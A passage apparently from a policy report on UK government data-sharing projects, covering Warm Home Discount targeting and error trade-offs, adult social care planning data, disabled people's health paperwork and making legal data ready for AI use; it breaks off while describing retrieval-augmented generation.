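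medConfidential also worried that economic growth would become a sufficient reason to share data, since any speculative project can promise growth. The well-being test in section 35 used to be a good answer to this. However, Parliament has since agreed to loosen the test in section 123 of the 2025 Act, which is in the part called *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*. This section lets an objective qualify if it assists a business with its trade, even if it doesn't improve any household's well-being. Ministers would still have to set each objective in regulations, and the change doesn't by itself entitle businesses to receive data.

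Finally, medConfidential wants people to have a straightforward way to keep their data out, and many focus group participants also suggested an opt-out. How sensible this is depends on the use. An opt-out from fraud checks would appeal most to fraudsters, and an opt-out from a discount scheme could cost poor households money they're entitled to. People who opted out of model training would lose nothing directly, although the model might work less well for groups who opt out in large numbers. People also have the least to gain personally from model training, so an opt-out makes the most sense there.

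### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to share less. The *Code of Practice for public authorities disclosing information* recommends yes-or-no answers where possible, tells bodies to assess the privacy risks before sharing anything, and requires agreements to specify when the recipient will delete the data. Bodies are also not supposed to build new identity registers from linked datasets. However, an official who sees only "no" can't tell if HMRC has looked up a different person with the same name, a mistake the full record might have made obvious. A scheme that shares very little therefore needs a good way for people to challenge the answer.

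For research, the main safeguard is a secure environment in which approved people can analyse data without taking a copy away. The focus groups found this reassuring, though some participants worried about researchers taking screenshots at home. DARE UK wants the NDL to connect existing secure environments rather than move everything into one. medConfidential distrusts DARE UK's designs and claims they would let users hide their activity from the institutions that run the environments.

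The Health Data Research Service will be a major test of this approach. The UK government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, are investing up to £600 million in it. Delivery is due to begin by December 2026, and the service is due to be fully operational by December 2030. Understanding Patient Data says it is still unclear how the service will define and protect public benefit.

Published records let outsiders check what the government is doing. The Central Digital & Data Office's *Digital Economy Act register* covers sharing agreements made under the 2017 Act's public service, debt, fraud and civil registration powers, but not sharing under other laws. Central government departments are also supposed to publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps its own register of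 automated government systems. A document in the UK Parliament's papers on the 2025 Act cites that register.

The woman who earned £14,000 could learn from these records that HMRC shares data with a department that uses software to sort claims. To find out why the software rejected her own claim, she would have to ask for her data or wait for a notice under Article 22C. The department would have to give her that notice only if no human had been meaningfully involved in the decision.

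## Directing energy bill support to the households that need it

The woman who earned £14,000 last year could miss out on help with her energy bills even if every department handled her data lawfully and without a mistake. Suppose she lives alone in England, has £9,000 a year left after paying her rent, and uses an oxygen concentrator that runs for most of the day. She doesn't get Universal Credit or any other means-tested benefit, meaning one that depends on having a low income. Whether she gets help depends on four things that people often confuse:

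- Need is whether she can afford the energy she has to use. By the definition in Public First's *Closing the Fuel Poverty Gap* (2025), a household is fuel poor if it spends more than 10% of its income on energy after housing costs. A typical bill in late 2026 was £1,723 a year, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Thinly spread support will leave struggling households behind*. That would take 19% of what she has left.
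- Eligibility is whether she meets a scheme's conditions. The Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the electricity bills of people on means-tested benefits, so she isn't eligible.
- Entitlement is whether the scheme has to pay her once she meets the conditions. In England and Wales it does, if her supplier takes part. In Scotland some eligible people have to apply to their supplier, which has limited funds and can turn them down, according to DESNZ's *Continuing the Warm Home Discount Scheme* (2026).
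- Take-up is the share of entitled people who actually get the help. If she could get Universal Credit but has never claimed it, she loses the discount as well.

### What each department knows

HMRC has the woman's earnings, and DESNZ has figures on how much energy properties use. DWP would have some information about her health if she had claimed a disability benefit. Her supplier knows how much energy she buys. But suppliers don't hold household incomes, as the TUC's *Domestic energy support policy proposal* (2026) points out, so they can't tell on their own which customers are poor.

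No single dataset that the kickstarter project proposed to combine would be enough to identify the woman. Many people with low pay have a well-paid partner, and many with high energy use have a large house. A low income and a high bill at the same address are much better evidence of a problem, even if DWP has no record of her. This is the strongest argument for the project, because the current scheme depends almost entirely on DWP's records. However, the January announcement didn't specify the income and bill thresholds, which would heavily affect the results.

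### How the Warm Home Discount finds people

The government already links data to pay the Warm Home Discount. Each year DESNZ sets a qualifying date in late August. Officials match DWP's records of who was on a qualifying benefit that day against participating electricity suppliers' customer accounts. The claimant, their partner or their legal representative must be named on the bill. Officials also use Ordnance Survey address data to exclude properties that don't qualify, such as care homes and most caravans.

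The government then sends suppliers "rebate notices" for the customers they have to pay, and the suppliers take £150 off the bills. A supplier doesn't need to know anyone's income to do this, but it can infer that someone in the household gets a means-tested benefit. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Energy Supply* (2026), suppliers have also been allowed since early 2026 to reuse this data to find customers for debt relief, other bill support or energy efficiency upgrades. They can automatically add most pensioners who get the discount to their priority services register.

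If officials can't match a claimant to an account, they send a letter asking the person to ring a helpline. DESNZ's *Warm Home Discount* (2025), which sets out last winter's rules, calls this the "sweep-up". *Warm Home Discount statistics, 2025 to 2026* (2026) reports that 5.3 million households got the discount automatically last winter, 96% of the total, and another 224,000 got it through the helpline. In its plans for the scheme, DESNZ describes the 96% as a share of "qualifying households", but the figure leaves out people who got a letter and never rang, so it isn't a take-up rate.

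A missed match does less harm here than in HMRC's child benefit checks, because the household loses £150 rather than a regular income. Missed payments used to be hard to correct after the scheme year had ended. From this winter, the energy secretary can order a late payment to someone who missed out because of an administrative or data-matching error.

#### The 2025 change in eligibility

Until the winter of 2024/25, claimants in England and Wales also had to live in a home that was expensive to heat, unless they received the Guarantee Credit part of Pension Credit. DESNZ dropped this requirement for 2025/26, so claimants needed only a qualifying benefit and a name on the bill.

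The number of households that got the discount rose by 2.29 million, or 71%, to 5.52 million. This count excludes Scottish households that apply to their suppliers, who numbered about 186,000 the year before. In England and Wales, the share of households with the discount rose from 11.7% to 20.0%. Flats went from having one of the lowest rates to one of the highest, because many had previously failed the heating test. Almost half of households in social housing now get the discount, compared with 9.1% of owner-occupiers.

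The change made many more poor households eligible and made the rules much easier to explain. But DESNZ removed the only part of the rules that took account of energy costs. A family on Universal Credit now gets £150 even if they live in a small, well-insulated flat, while the woman with the oxygen concentrator still gets nothing.

#### The rules for winter 2026 to 2027

The Warm Home Discount will run until 2030/31 and is still worth £150 this winter. DESNZ has merged the two groups of claimants in England and Wales into a single "Core Group" without changing who qualifies. The qualifying benefits are Universal Credit, Housing Benefit, Pension Credit and income-related Employment and Support Allowance, according to the government's *Millions reminded to get £150 off energy bills this winter*. The qualifying date was 23 August 2026. According to Age UK's *Warm Home Discount*, letters go out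 between November and January, and suppliers apply the discount by the end of March. Age UK also says people who need the helpline have until 26 February 2027 to call.

More people in Scotland now get the discount automatically. They include everyone on Pension Credit and people whose Universal Credit includes an extra amount for a disability or health condition, according to the Scottish page of the official guide, *Warm Home Discount Scheme*. Others have to apply to their supplier. DESNZ planned to open these applications to people on Adult Disability Payment, which isn't means-tested. If the woman lived in Scotland and received that benefit, she might be able to get the £150.

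### Missed households and wrong payments

Any rule for choosing households will miss some that should get support (exclusion errors) and pay some that shouldn't (inclusion errors).

In a hypothetical area with 1,000,000 households, 100,000 are in need. A rule that flags 80% of the households in need and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would find 80,000 and miss 20,000. It would also flag 45,000 of the 900,000 households that aren't in need. Of the 125,000 households flagged in total, 36% wouldn't be in need. This share is high because the 5% error rate applies to a group nine times as large as the group in need.

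Officials could make the rule stricter by lowering the income limit, or looser by raising it. The table uses invented but plausible error rates for both, and assumes a fixed budget of £12.5 million.

| Rule | In need and found | In need but missed | Flagged but not in need | Share of flagged households not in need | Payment per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: finds 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 80,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 | 36% | £100 |
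| Stricter: finds 60%, wrongly flags 1% | 60,000 | 40,000 | 9,000 | 13% | £181 |
| Looser: finds 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 135,000 | 59% | £54 |

The stricter rule wastes far less money but misses twice as many households in need. The looser rule misses hardly anyone, but the payment falls to £54, which may be too little to make a difference. Choosing between them is a political judgement about how bad it is to leave someone without help.

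Better data can reduce both errors at once. If adding energy use to earnings let officials find 90% of the households in need and wrongly flag only 2% of the rest, they would miss 10,000 and wrongly pay 18,000. The kickstarter could have tested whether real data gives an improvement like this, but only if the project team had a sample of households whose circumstances they had checked another way, such as by interview. Without that sample, they could count the households a rule flags but couldn't measure its errors.

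### Proposals to use income or energy use

The Warm Home Discount often fails to match support to need, even when officials apply its rules perfectly. Public First, a consultancy, used a household spending survey to estimate that the expanded scheme would leave out about 2.5 million fuel-poor households, more than it would help. Around 2.2 million of those left out were low-income, disabled or older households. If the scheme pays over 5.5 million households in total and fewer than 2.5 million of them are fuel poor, more than half of the households it pays aren't fuel poor by this definition.

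That comparison is rough, because Public First made its estimate before the first winter of the expanded scheme. The 10% line is also fairly arbitrary, and a family on Universal Credit that spends 9% of its income on energy is hardly comfortable. Age UK, which campaigns for more generous support, describes the report as its own in *Closing the fuel poverty gap* (2025). But the gap is large, so benefit receipt is probably still a poor guide to who struggles with energy bills.

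#### An income test

The Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, proposed an income test in *Billing me softly* (2026). A household would qualify if its highest earner had an income below £24,000. This would reach about 40% of all households, including 75% of those in the poorest 40% by income.

Three quarters of the poorest 40% is 30% of all households, so the other 10% that qualify must be better off. About a quarter of the households that get the money would therefore be outside the target group, and a quarter of the target group would miss out. These error rates are lower than Public First's figures imply for the Warm Home Discount, but it's also much easier to identify the poorest 40% of households than those that can't afford to heat their homes.

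The scheme would cost £2 billion and pay an average of £175. It could instead pay about £220 to those with incomes below £18,000 and £85 to the rest. The woman would then get £220, although the test does not account for her oxygen concentrator.

The Resolution Foundation wants the government to eventually use HMRC data to enrol people automatically. For this winter, it proposed that people declare their own income and HMRC check it afterwards, which it called "imperfect but deliverable". That would have avoided waiting for departments to link their records, but people would have had to apply, and some of those in need wouldn't have done so.

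#### Discounts linked to energy use

A cut in the price of each unit of energy helps heavy users the most, whether that is the woman or a rich family with a heated swimming pool. The government took costs off energy bills in April 2026, and the Resolution Foundation's *Power cut* (2026) estimated that the typical household would save around £135. It also estimated that 27% of households would save less than £100 and 24% would save more than £200, with about 1.8 million saving over £300.

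Several organisations have therefore proposed a social tariff, a cheaper energy deal for certain customers. Citizens Advice wanted the government to introduce one by spring 2024. Eligibility would have depended on both household income and energy consumption, so people on low incomes who don't get benefits could also have qualified. The state would have identified eligible customers without requiring them to apply, and suppliers would have delivered the discount. Officials would need much the same data for this as the kickstarter set out to combine two years later.

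Public First modelled a percentage discount on the unit price as one of three options. A later Resolution Foundation proposal would save poorer households about £310 a year on average and high-need families about £520, according to Credit Strategy's *UK government urged to launch ‘social tariff’ to help vulnerable households*. Age UK asked for a simpler short-term measure, a £400 Warm Home Discount with another £100 for people on disability benefits. It also asked for a law change to let DWP and HMRC share data to find people at risk of fuel poverty.

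All of these figures come from models of schemes that nobody has run. The models assume the government can find the households it wants to pay, so they can't show how many it would miss because of a wrong address or an out-of-date income record.

### Would joined-up data reach those who need help most?

The energy project is meant to get help to the households that need it most by joining up data. This can work only if the data is up to date and shows which households need support, the rule for deciding who gets it is fair, and the support is large enough to help.

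Earnings data would help to show need because it covers low earners who don't claim benefits. Energy use is harder to interpret, since a low bill could mean that a home is small and efficient or that someone is sitting in the cold. Jonathan Marshall said in the Resolution Foundation's *Government must be ready to provide targeted energy support* that families in the poorest places cut their heating by more than those in the richest during the last energy crisis, and that most still don't heat their homes as much as they used to. A rule based on high energy use would miss many of these families. The legal definition of fuel poverty avoids this by using the cost of keeping a home reasonably warm, whatever the household spends. To estimate that cost, officials would need data on the building as well as meter readings.

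There is also a gap in the health data. NEA, a fuel poverty charity, supports sharing income data but argues that income alone doesn't show who is most at risk from a cold home. The main data-sharing powers don't cover health bodies, so the project could have a record of the woman's condition only if she had claimed a disability benefit from DWP. *A better approach to energy bill support* (2026), by the suppliers' trade body Energy UK, suggested using those benefit records to give people on Personal Independence Payment or Disability Living Allowance automatic support this winter if the kickstarter wasn't ready.

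Joined-up data could pick up changes in income sooner than the Warm Home Discount, which bases eligibility on a single date in August. Someone who loses their job in October and starts claiming Universal Credit has to wait until the following winter for the discount. Employers report wages to HMRC every time they pay them, so officials could spot a sudden drop in pay within weeks. But many self-employed people report their profits up to ten months after the tax year ends, and their incomes tend to vary the most. A scheme would need to let them report changes themselves.

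Fairness is harder to achieve, because HMRC taxes individuals but households share bills. Under the £24,000 test, a couple earning £23,000 each would qualify with a joint income of £46,000, while a single mother of three earning £25,000 would not. The Resolution Foundation suggested a higher limit for households with children, which would help, but officials would then need to know which children live where. People whose records are hard to link would also be more likely to miss out.

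The Warm Home Discount has its own fairness problem, because a levy on everyone's energy bills pays for it. The woman pays the levy but gets no discount. Some respondents to DESNZ's consultation wanted general taxation to fund the scheme instead. DESNZ kept the levy, and cited its effect on other customers' bills as a reason not to widen eligibility or raise the payment.

Data can't do much about the size of the payment either. Respondents told DESNZ that the discount now buys about half as much energy as when the scheme began in 2011, and some suggested raising it to £300 or £400. In January 2027 the typical annual bill under the price cap, the regulator's limit on energy prices, will rise from £1,723 to £2,166. The £443 increase is almost three times the discount. If prices stayed that high for a year, most households receiving the £150 would still be worse off than before, even if it were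 perfectly targeted.

### What the project had produced by December 2026

As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have published any results from the energy project, such as the number of households linked, the match rate or an estimate of how many struggling households the combined data would find or miss. There is also no sign that any household has received money because of the project.

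The clearest progress was on the law, where draft regulations would add DSIT and DESNZ to the list of bodies that can share data under the fuel poverty objective. Neither was on the list when the government launched the project in January, even though DSIT led it. DSIT's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026) attributes DESNZ's absence to an oversight when the government created the department in 2023.

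Baroness Lloyd, a minister, presented the regulations to a House of Lords committee on 2 September, as recorded in Hansard's *Digital Government (Disclosure of Information) Regulations 2026* (2026). She said that adding DSIT would support the kickstarter, which "seeks to bring together cross-government data". More than seven months after the launch, she was still describing the project's aims, and the regulations it needed were still in draft. The draft also named a department that no longer existed, but the government planned to make the regulations anyway and correct the name later.

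The same regulations would let public bodies share data with suppliers for a scheme to write off between £500 million and £1 billion of energy debt. The scheme's first phase is for people on means-tested benefits, so the woman would miss out on that too.

Energy UK warned in March that the kickstarter would help this winter only if the government delivered it within five months, which it did not. On 24 November, HM Treasury's *20 million households to receive £100 payment* (2026) set out a much simpler scheme. From January, up to 20 million households in England in council tax bands A to D will get £100. Councils will pay about 13 million of them automatically, using the bank details they hold for direct debits. Councils will also get a £100 million fund for vulnerable people who fall outside the main scheme, such as pensioners in larger homes with high heating costs.

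Council tax bands depend on the value of the property, so this rule targets need very loosely. Unlike the Warm Home Discount, it reaches the woman if she rents a flat in band B, but it also pays a well-off couple in band D. The payments could cost about £2 billion in England alone. Under the Resolution Foundation's income test, the same amount would have paid around 40% of households an average of £175. Ministers chose the rule without any published evidence from the project on what a more targeted scheme could achieve. They may have wanted to help most households anyway, so the choice doesn't prove that the linked data wasn't ready.

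Taken as a whole, the government's energy support favours poorer households to some extent. The Treasury estimated that the poorest fifth of households in England gain about £230 a year, compared with an average of around £160, according to Financial News' *Treasury says poorest fifth of English households gain £230 from energy support* (2026). On those figures, the poorest fifth receive about 29% of the money.

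Ministers are seeking wider powers through the Energy Independence Bill, introduced on 4 November. According to the End Fuel Poverty Coalition's *Energy Independence Bill introduced into Parliament* (2026), the bill would let them create support schemes through suppliers, including discounted tariffs, and share data to find households outside the official definition of fuel poverty. The coalition complained that the bill leaves some of the protections it wanted to later decisions and omits others. The bill had its second reading, its first full Commons debate, on 2 December, according to DESNZ's *Energy Secretary to protect Britain from “broken” energy system* (2026). If it passes, ministers will still have to decide who qualifies for a discounted tariff and how large the discount is.

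## Social care planning and health paperwork

Ministers designing a discounted energy tariff need to know roughly how many households would qualify, so they can use planning data, which consists of totals and averages for whole groups. Suppliers need casework data, meaning facts about a particular person or household, to identify who should get the discount.

Two of the kickstarter projects need different kinds of data. Get Adult Social Care Data gives councils and care providers figures about their area. The health paperwork project aims to spare disabled people from explaining the same condition to one office after another, which requires information about each person.

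Planning data often starts as records of individual cases. Councils in England send the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) records of individual requests for support, assessments and services. According to DHSC's *Adult social care client level data privacy notice*, this is the first national collection of its kind, and it will help officials plan services and compare areas. The government still holds the individual records even if a planner sees only totals.

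Wray reported that the National Data Library had only non-personal, aggregated data at its launch. The early years project could eventually contribute to a collection there, but the government said it would share the more detailed data only with the services that need it.

### Get Adult Social Care Data

In its guidance of 28 January 2026, DHSC (2026) lists what the service covers in England:

- care providers' locations and services, care home beds and how full they are, and the number of adults who receive care at home
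- unpaid care
- council funding for adult social care
- the local population's age, health, disabilities, dementia rates and economic circumstances
- councils' Market Position Statements, which set out what care each council expects to need and buy.

The data comes from care providers, councils and other sources. The occupancy figures probably come from Capacity Tracker, an online system where care homes report their empty beds. According to *Adult social care in England statistics*, hospital staff also use it to find places for patients who are ready to leave. They need today's figure for each home, whereas a planner can use an area's average.

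Only council officers and staff of providers registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the care regulator, can use the service. DHSC checks providers' staff against names and email addresses from the CQC, according to its *Our privacy notice*. Nobody sees person-level data. DHSC's *Terms of use* (2026) sets out three labels for the other data. Users can share "published data" with anyone. They must keep data marked "not for sharing externally" inside their organisation and out of public AI tools that might train on it. A provider can share its own data freely, and DHSC doesn't show that data to other providers.

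#### Protecting small numbers

Published statistics can reveal facts about a person or business even when they leave out individual records. If a table shows one person under 50 with dementia in a village, the neighbours may know who it is. If an area has two care homes of the same size with an average occupancy of 85%, the manager of the one that is 95% full can work out that the other is 75% full.

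Statisticians usually deal with this by hiding small counts, rounding them or merging small areas. Hiding one number may not be enough. If a table shows a total of 12 and two of its three groups as 5 and 4, anyone can work out that the third is 3, so the statistician has to hide another number too. DHSC doesn't explain which method it uses in its guidance, terms of use or privacy notice. It puts its notes on sources and methods inside the service, where the public can't check them.

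#### How a provider or council would use it

A company thinking of opening a care home for people with dementia could look up how common dementia is in the area, how full the existing homes are, and whether the council wants more care home places or would rather pay for care at home. A council could use the same figures to spot an area where many people have dementia and the homes are nearly full.

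The service doesn't cover the quality of care, outcomes for the people who receive it, hospital discharges or the workforce. These gaps matter even when counting beds. In May 2026, 11.1% of non-specialist residential beds were empty and available, and another 3.1% were empty but could not take a new resident, according to *Adult social care provider statistics, England*. An occupancy rate alone wouldn't separate the two groups, and without workforce data a planner couldn't tell whether a shortage of carers had made beds unavailable.

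#### Users and evaluation

The service is live, but at the end of August 2026 it was still a beta that DHSC was testing and improving. In June, DHSC started emailing invitations to all providers' nominated individuals, who supervise care for a provider, and to the registered managers who run services day to day. Care Provider Alliance's *Find out what care services your community needs the most*, which publicised the invitations, reports that 91% of existing users surveyed had better access to information because of the service. It doesn't give the number surveyed, and people who had already signed up were likely to view the service favourably. Better access also doesn't show that anyone made a better decision. DHSC doesn't appear to have published the total number of users or an evaluation of the service's effect on planning.

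The fullest public review, which DHSC (2026) published in March 2026, assessed a prototype in September 2024. A panel found that the team had met all 14 points of the government's standard for digital services. The team had spoken to 80 users and tried a language model that summarised the data. But the team had done no accessibility testing, and only 28% of the people it surveyed had replied. DHSC's guidance for the live service doesn't mention AI summaries.

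These dates also show that the kickstarter took over a project already well advanced. VODG's *Get the Insights you Need to Plan and Grow Your Care Services* (2025) advertised the service to disability care providers in December, the month before the government announced the kickstarters. It is hard to see what the kickstarter added. In this case, the press release's promise to "deliver" the service was closer to the truth than the companion document's more cautious wording.

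The press release was premature, at best, in saying the service would support researchers and the NHS. The team counted academic researchers among its main users in 2024, but the August 2026 terms still describe a service only for care providers and councils.

### The health paperwork project

People with a health condition or disability may need more than 40 services from nine organisations, according to GDS's *Making services work together* (2025). DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025) makes the stronger claim that managing a condition "requires interaction with more than 40 services". The GDS wording is more believable, because few people would need every service on the list, which includes a bus pass, talking therapy and diabetes prevention. GDS doesn't explain how it counted the services.

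Using even a few services can involve a lot of repetition. Suppose the woman with the oxygen concentrator has trouble walking and needs time off work.

| What she asks for | Who decides | What she has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for the extra costs of disability | DWP | How her condition affects everyday tasks and getting around |
| A Blue Badge parking permit | Her council | How much difficulty she has walking |
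| Council Tax Reduction | Her council | Her income, savings and household |
| Sick pay | Her employer | That she is too ill to work, usually with a fit note from a clinician |

GDS had already tested one way to help people like her. In South Tyneside, patients who got a fit note from a physiotherapist at their GP practice also got a text linking to an online tool, which explained the support available to people who might struggle to keep their jobs. Users spent most of their time on the pages about fit notes, sick pay and returning to work, according to GDS's *Helping people with health and work* (2026). GDS says the text made people more aware of support, but doesn't say how many people took part or whether any stayed in work as a result.

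The prototype helped people find services, which is easier than saving them from giving the same information repeatedly, because a well-timed text message needs very little data sharing. GDS published its findings on 19 January 2026, a week before the government announced the kickstarter. As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have published any results from the kickstarter.

### Where the nine-day figure comes from

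The government gave no source for its claim that people with long-term conditions and disabilities spend nine working days a year on health admin. A week earlier, GDS had written that people spend "up to nine working days" and named the study behind the figure, *Everyday Administrative Burdens and Inequality* (Martin, Delaney and Doyle, 2022). The researchers surveyed 2,243 UK adults online in July 2021, asking some about the previous day and others about the past month. The health tasks included finding a doctor, booking appointments, filling in forms and applying for health-related benefits.

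Health tasks took an average of 5.1 minutes a day across the whole sample, and 11.9 minutes among the 958 people who had done any. Over 365 days, 11.9 minutes a day comes to about 72 hours, or nine eight-hour days. GDS doesn't show its calculation, but it probably arrived at the figure this way.

If so, it isn't a figure for disabled people, because the 958 included anyone who had booked a GP appointment. Only about 15% of the whole sample rated their physical or mental health as bad, so at least 600 of the 958 did not, though some of them may have had a long-term condition that was under control.

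The calculation also exaggerates the time for people who answered about the previous day. Suppose a man spends an hour on hospital forms once a month, which is 12 hours a year. If he answers the survey the day after, the calculation treats that hour as daily and gives 365 hours a year. The average for the whole sample avoids this problem because it includes everyone who did none of this work that day. That average is about four working days a year per adult.

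The true figure for people in poor health could still be nine days or more. Among people who did any health tasks, those in poor health spent about seven minutes a day longer on them than others did. But people reported 85 minutes a day of admin of all kinds when asked about the previous day and only 32 when asked about the past month, so the results depended heavily on the question. The researchers thought they had underestimated the burden, because people who find admin difficult are less likely to fill in a survey.

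The survey didn't ask how often people had to repeat themselves, so even a better number wouldn't show how much time the project could save. Some tasks, such as booking appointments, would remain even if every department shared its data. *Experiences of administrative burden in context* (2025) has newer, nationally representative data from the UK and four other countries, but it covers dealings with government in general.

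The same study supports a better argument for the project, which is that paperwork may do more harm by stopping people from claiming than by using up their time. The researchers asked people how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to claim a one-off government payment worth a week's income. Those who would have to fill in a short form averaged 4.6, while those who faced a ten-page form and an appointment in person averaged about 3.7. An unpleasant phone call with an official also put people off, and had a significantly larger effect on those in poor health. The claims were hypothetical, but the researchers assigned the versions at random, so the extra burden very likely caused the difference.

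### What telling the government once would require

The services would need to know they were dealing with the same person for the woman to explain her condition only once. Her physiotherapist identifies her by an NHS number and DWP by a National Insurance number. In 2021 people had 44 different accounts and ways to prove their identity to government, according to DSIT's review. The government plans a digital ID that would build on GOV.UK One Login and give services "a consistent way to know who people are", according to *Join up public sector services*. That would help with new applications, but staff would still have to connect her old records to the new ID.

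The services would also need common definitions. Her fit note shows that she can't do her job at the moment, but the council can't use it to tell whether she can walk across a car park. Some PIP awards already count as proof for a Blue Badge, because both depend on how well someone can get around. That wouldn't work for Council Tax Reduction, which depends mostly on income. Sharing particular facts therefore makes more sense than creating a single "disabled" label for every service.

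She should also have a say in who sees her information. She might want DWP to confirm her PIP award to the council without sharing her medical history. Asking for her consent each time would bring back some of the paperwork, and she wouldn't have much choice if refusing delayed her claim.

Finally, mistakes would spread further. At present, if a DWP assessor wrongly writes that a claimant can walk easily, the claimant has one decision to challenge. If the council relied on the same record, the claimant could lose her Blue Badge as well. Someone would need to track every service that received the record and send each one the correction. Older computer systems make this harder. People can apply for Pension Credit online, for example, but staff then have to retype the details into several separate systems.

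### When sharing could cost someone a benefit

Suppose the woman gets PIP because she can barely walk, and her physiotherapist later notes that she managed to walk 200 metres. If the NHS sends DWP her notes, she may not have to collect medical evidence for her next PIP review. But DWP could also take that walk as a sign that she no longer qualifies, and bring the review forward.

DWP could reasonably look into it. PIP depends on how her condition affects her, and if she has recovered, she may no longer be entitled to it. But the physiotherapist wrote the note to plan her treatment. It records one walk, perhaps on a good day, and may not mention that she spent the next two days in bed. HMRC made a similar mistake when it treated flight records as evidence of where families lived.

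Her consent wouldn't settle the matter if she agreed in order to avoid a form and didn't realise that she was risking her income. Data protection law's exception for social security might also let DWP reuse the notes. Once patients found out, some would tell their physiotherapists less, which would make their treatment worse and the shared data less accurate.

The government could avoid most of this risk by treating the two directions of data sharing differently. When DWP confirms a PIP award to the council, the woman avoids a second assessment and DWP learns little except that she wants a Blue Badge. Before the NHS sends her medical notes to DWP, she should know that they could lead to a review and be able to provide evidence another way. If the notes suggest that she has improved, DWP should ask her and keep paying her until it has decided. Some people would get money for a few months longer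 than they should, but that is a smaller harm than cutting off a disabled person's income because of a misread note.

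## Preparing legal and weather data for AI

AI systems can make mistakes with government data because they get the text or numbers without the background knowledge that staff have. Two of the kickstarter projects tried to address this, one for the National Archives' legal data and the other for the Met Office's weather data.

### What "AI-ready" means

The official definition is in the UK government's *Guidelines and best practices for making government datasets ready for AI* (2026), dated 19 January, a week before the announcement. It builds on work by the Open Data Institute (ODI), which *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) sets out for researchers. The guidelines have ten principles in four groups. The examples in the last column of this table don't come from the guidelines.

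| Principle | What the publisher should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *Technical* | | |
| Granularity | Keep detailed and summarised versions, and say what each is for | Hourly temperatures as well as monthly averages |
| Complexity and diversity | Handle text, images, maps and tables, and split long text into searchable pieces | Split an Act into its sections |
| Scale and performance | Cope with heavy use without moving huge files around | Let a user fetch one town's forecast |
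| *Data and metadata* | | |
| Quality | Check that data is accurate, consistent and fresh | Apply amendments to an Act promptly |
| Data as a product | Name an owner and publish an update schedule | Tell users who corrects a wrong date |
| Logic and context | Record why and how staff collected the data | Say whether a temperature was measured or modelled |
| *Organisation* | | |
| Governance | Decide who handles access, quality and incidents | Name the person who can withdraw a faulty file |
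| Sharing | Use common standards so others can combine data | Use the same location codes for roads and weather |
| Skills and documentation | Provide glossaries and access to experts | Explain what "in force" means |
| *Law and ethics* | | |
| Security and compliance | Establish the legal basis, control access and disclose known biases | Protect people named in judgments |

AI-ready data has to suit a particular use, and people often confuse it with open data and machine-readable data. Open data has a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Machine-readable data is in a format that software can process, such as a table rather than a scanned page. HMRC could make its earnings records AI-ready for a system inside the department without making them open. A spreadsheet with a column called "val_2" is machine-readable but not AI-ready, because no AI system can reliably tell what the column contains.

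The Open Data Institute (ODI) has some evidence that publishing data openly isn't enough to make it usable by AI. As of April 2024, Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train AI models, had copied 13,556 pages from the government's open data portal. The ODI then asked AI models 195 questions, and they correctly cited the portal's statistics for only five (2.6%). That percentage is out of date, because the models are old and many newer systems can search the web as they answer. But *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the ODI built a trial version of the National Data Library from more than 100,000 public datasets and still concluded that the data was "not yet usable" for AI.

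The guidelines are a reasonable list of good habits, but they give no way to check whether a dataset has passed. They include a self-assessment checklist and suggest that departments could score themselves on a four-point scale, but set no minimum score. They are also inconsistent in places. They recommend CSV, the simple table format that most spreadsheets can open, but another passage advises against it for complex or large-scale AI work. Under the guidelines, data needs to be correct but not fully complete. This may be true of traffic counts, but a statute with one amendment missing can be wrong.

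Departments don't have to follow the guidelines either. *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), which covers plans as of October, puts "mandating data publication or standards across government" outside the scope of the work.

### What the National Archives holds

The National Archives publishes the UK's legislation on legislation.gov.uk and court judgments on a separate service, Find Case Law. The legislation goes back to 1267 and includes laws made in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Open Data Institute's *Improving the UK digital statute book through collaborative maintenance* describes how legislation.gov.uk can show each law's original text, the changes that later laws made to it and the amended result.

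Legislation is already easy for software to use. The National Archives' *Bulk data availability and access to case law*, a reply to a freedom of information request, said that almost all content on the legislation website was free to reuse under the Open Government Licence. Programs can fetch it through an API, which lets one piece of software request data from another. Staff were also testing a research website with ready-made bulk downloads. The National Archives' *Fair use policy* (2026) requires automated users to identify themselves and stay under a rate limit. The limit matters more now that AI systems search the web for themselves. According to the guidelines, National Archives staff said that AI agents and bots were causing sudden surges in demand.

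Judgments are harder to reuse, mainly because of their licence rather than their format. Find Case Law stores them as XML, a text format that labels each part of a document, and people can also read them as web pages or PDFs, according to *A new service for the storing and distribution of Court judgements* by dxw, which built the service. Under The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, a company can copy judgments into a commercial product for free. But it needs a separate licence for "computational analysis", which includes searching the records in bulk to extract information and indexing them for a search engine. An AI system that searches every judgment for an answer would almost certainly need this separate licence.

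Judgments name people and describe their divorces, debts and illnesses, and The National Archives' *National Archives Find Case Law* explains that the licence is meant to protect this personal data. Users also have to keep to the current version of a judgment. This is easy for a system that looks up the judgment each time, but a developer who has already trained a model on it can't simply swap in the corrected text.

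The collection also has gaps. At its launch in April 2022, Find Case Law covered new decisions from the Supreme Court, Court of Appeal, High Court and Upper Tribunals, according to the UK government. *Digitising case law and opening up the justice system* (Sheridan and Welch) said the National Archives would work on adding the lower courts and tribunals. A year after the launch, *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives* (Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic, 2023) criticised the service for still not providing the full body of case law. The service covers England and Wales, so a Scottish business would need to look elsewhere for most Scottish court decisions.

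### How an AI system would answer one question

Suppose a café owner in Leeds has to let a barista go after five years and nine months of employment. The contract sets a notice period of one month. The owner asks an AI system, "How much notice do I have to give?"

A system that relies only on its training may well get this right, because thousands of web pages explain the rule. But it can't show that the rule is current. A more careful system retrieves the law first, in a method called retrieval-augmented generation:

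1. The developer splits legislation into short passages and turns each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning.
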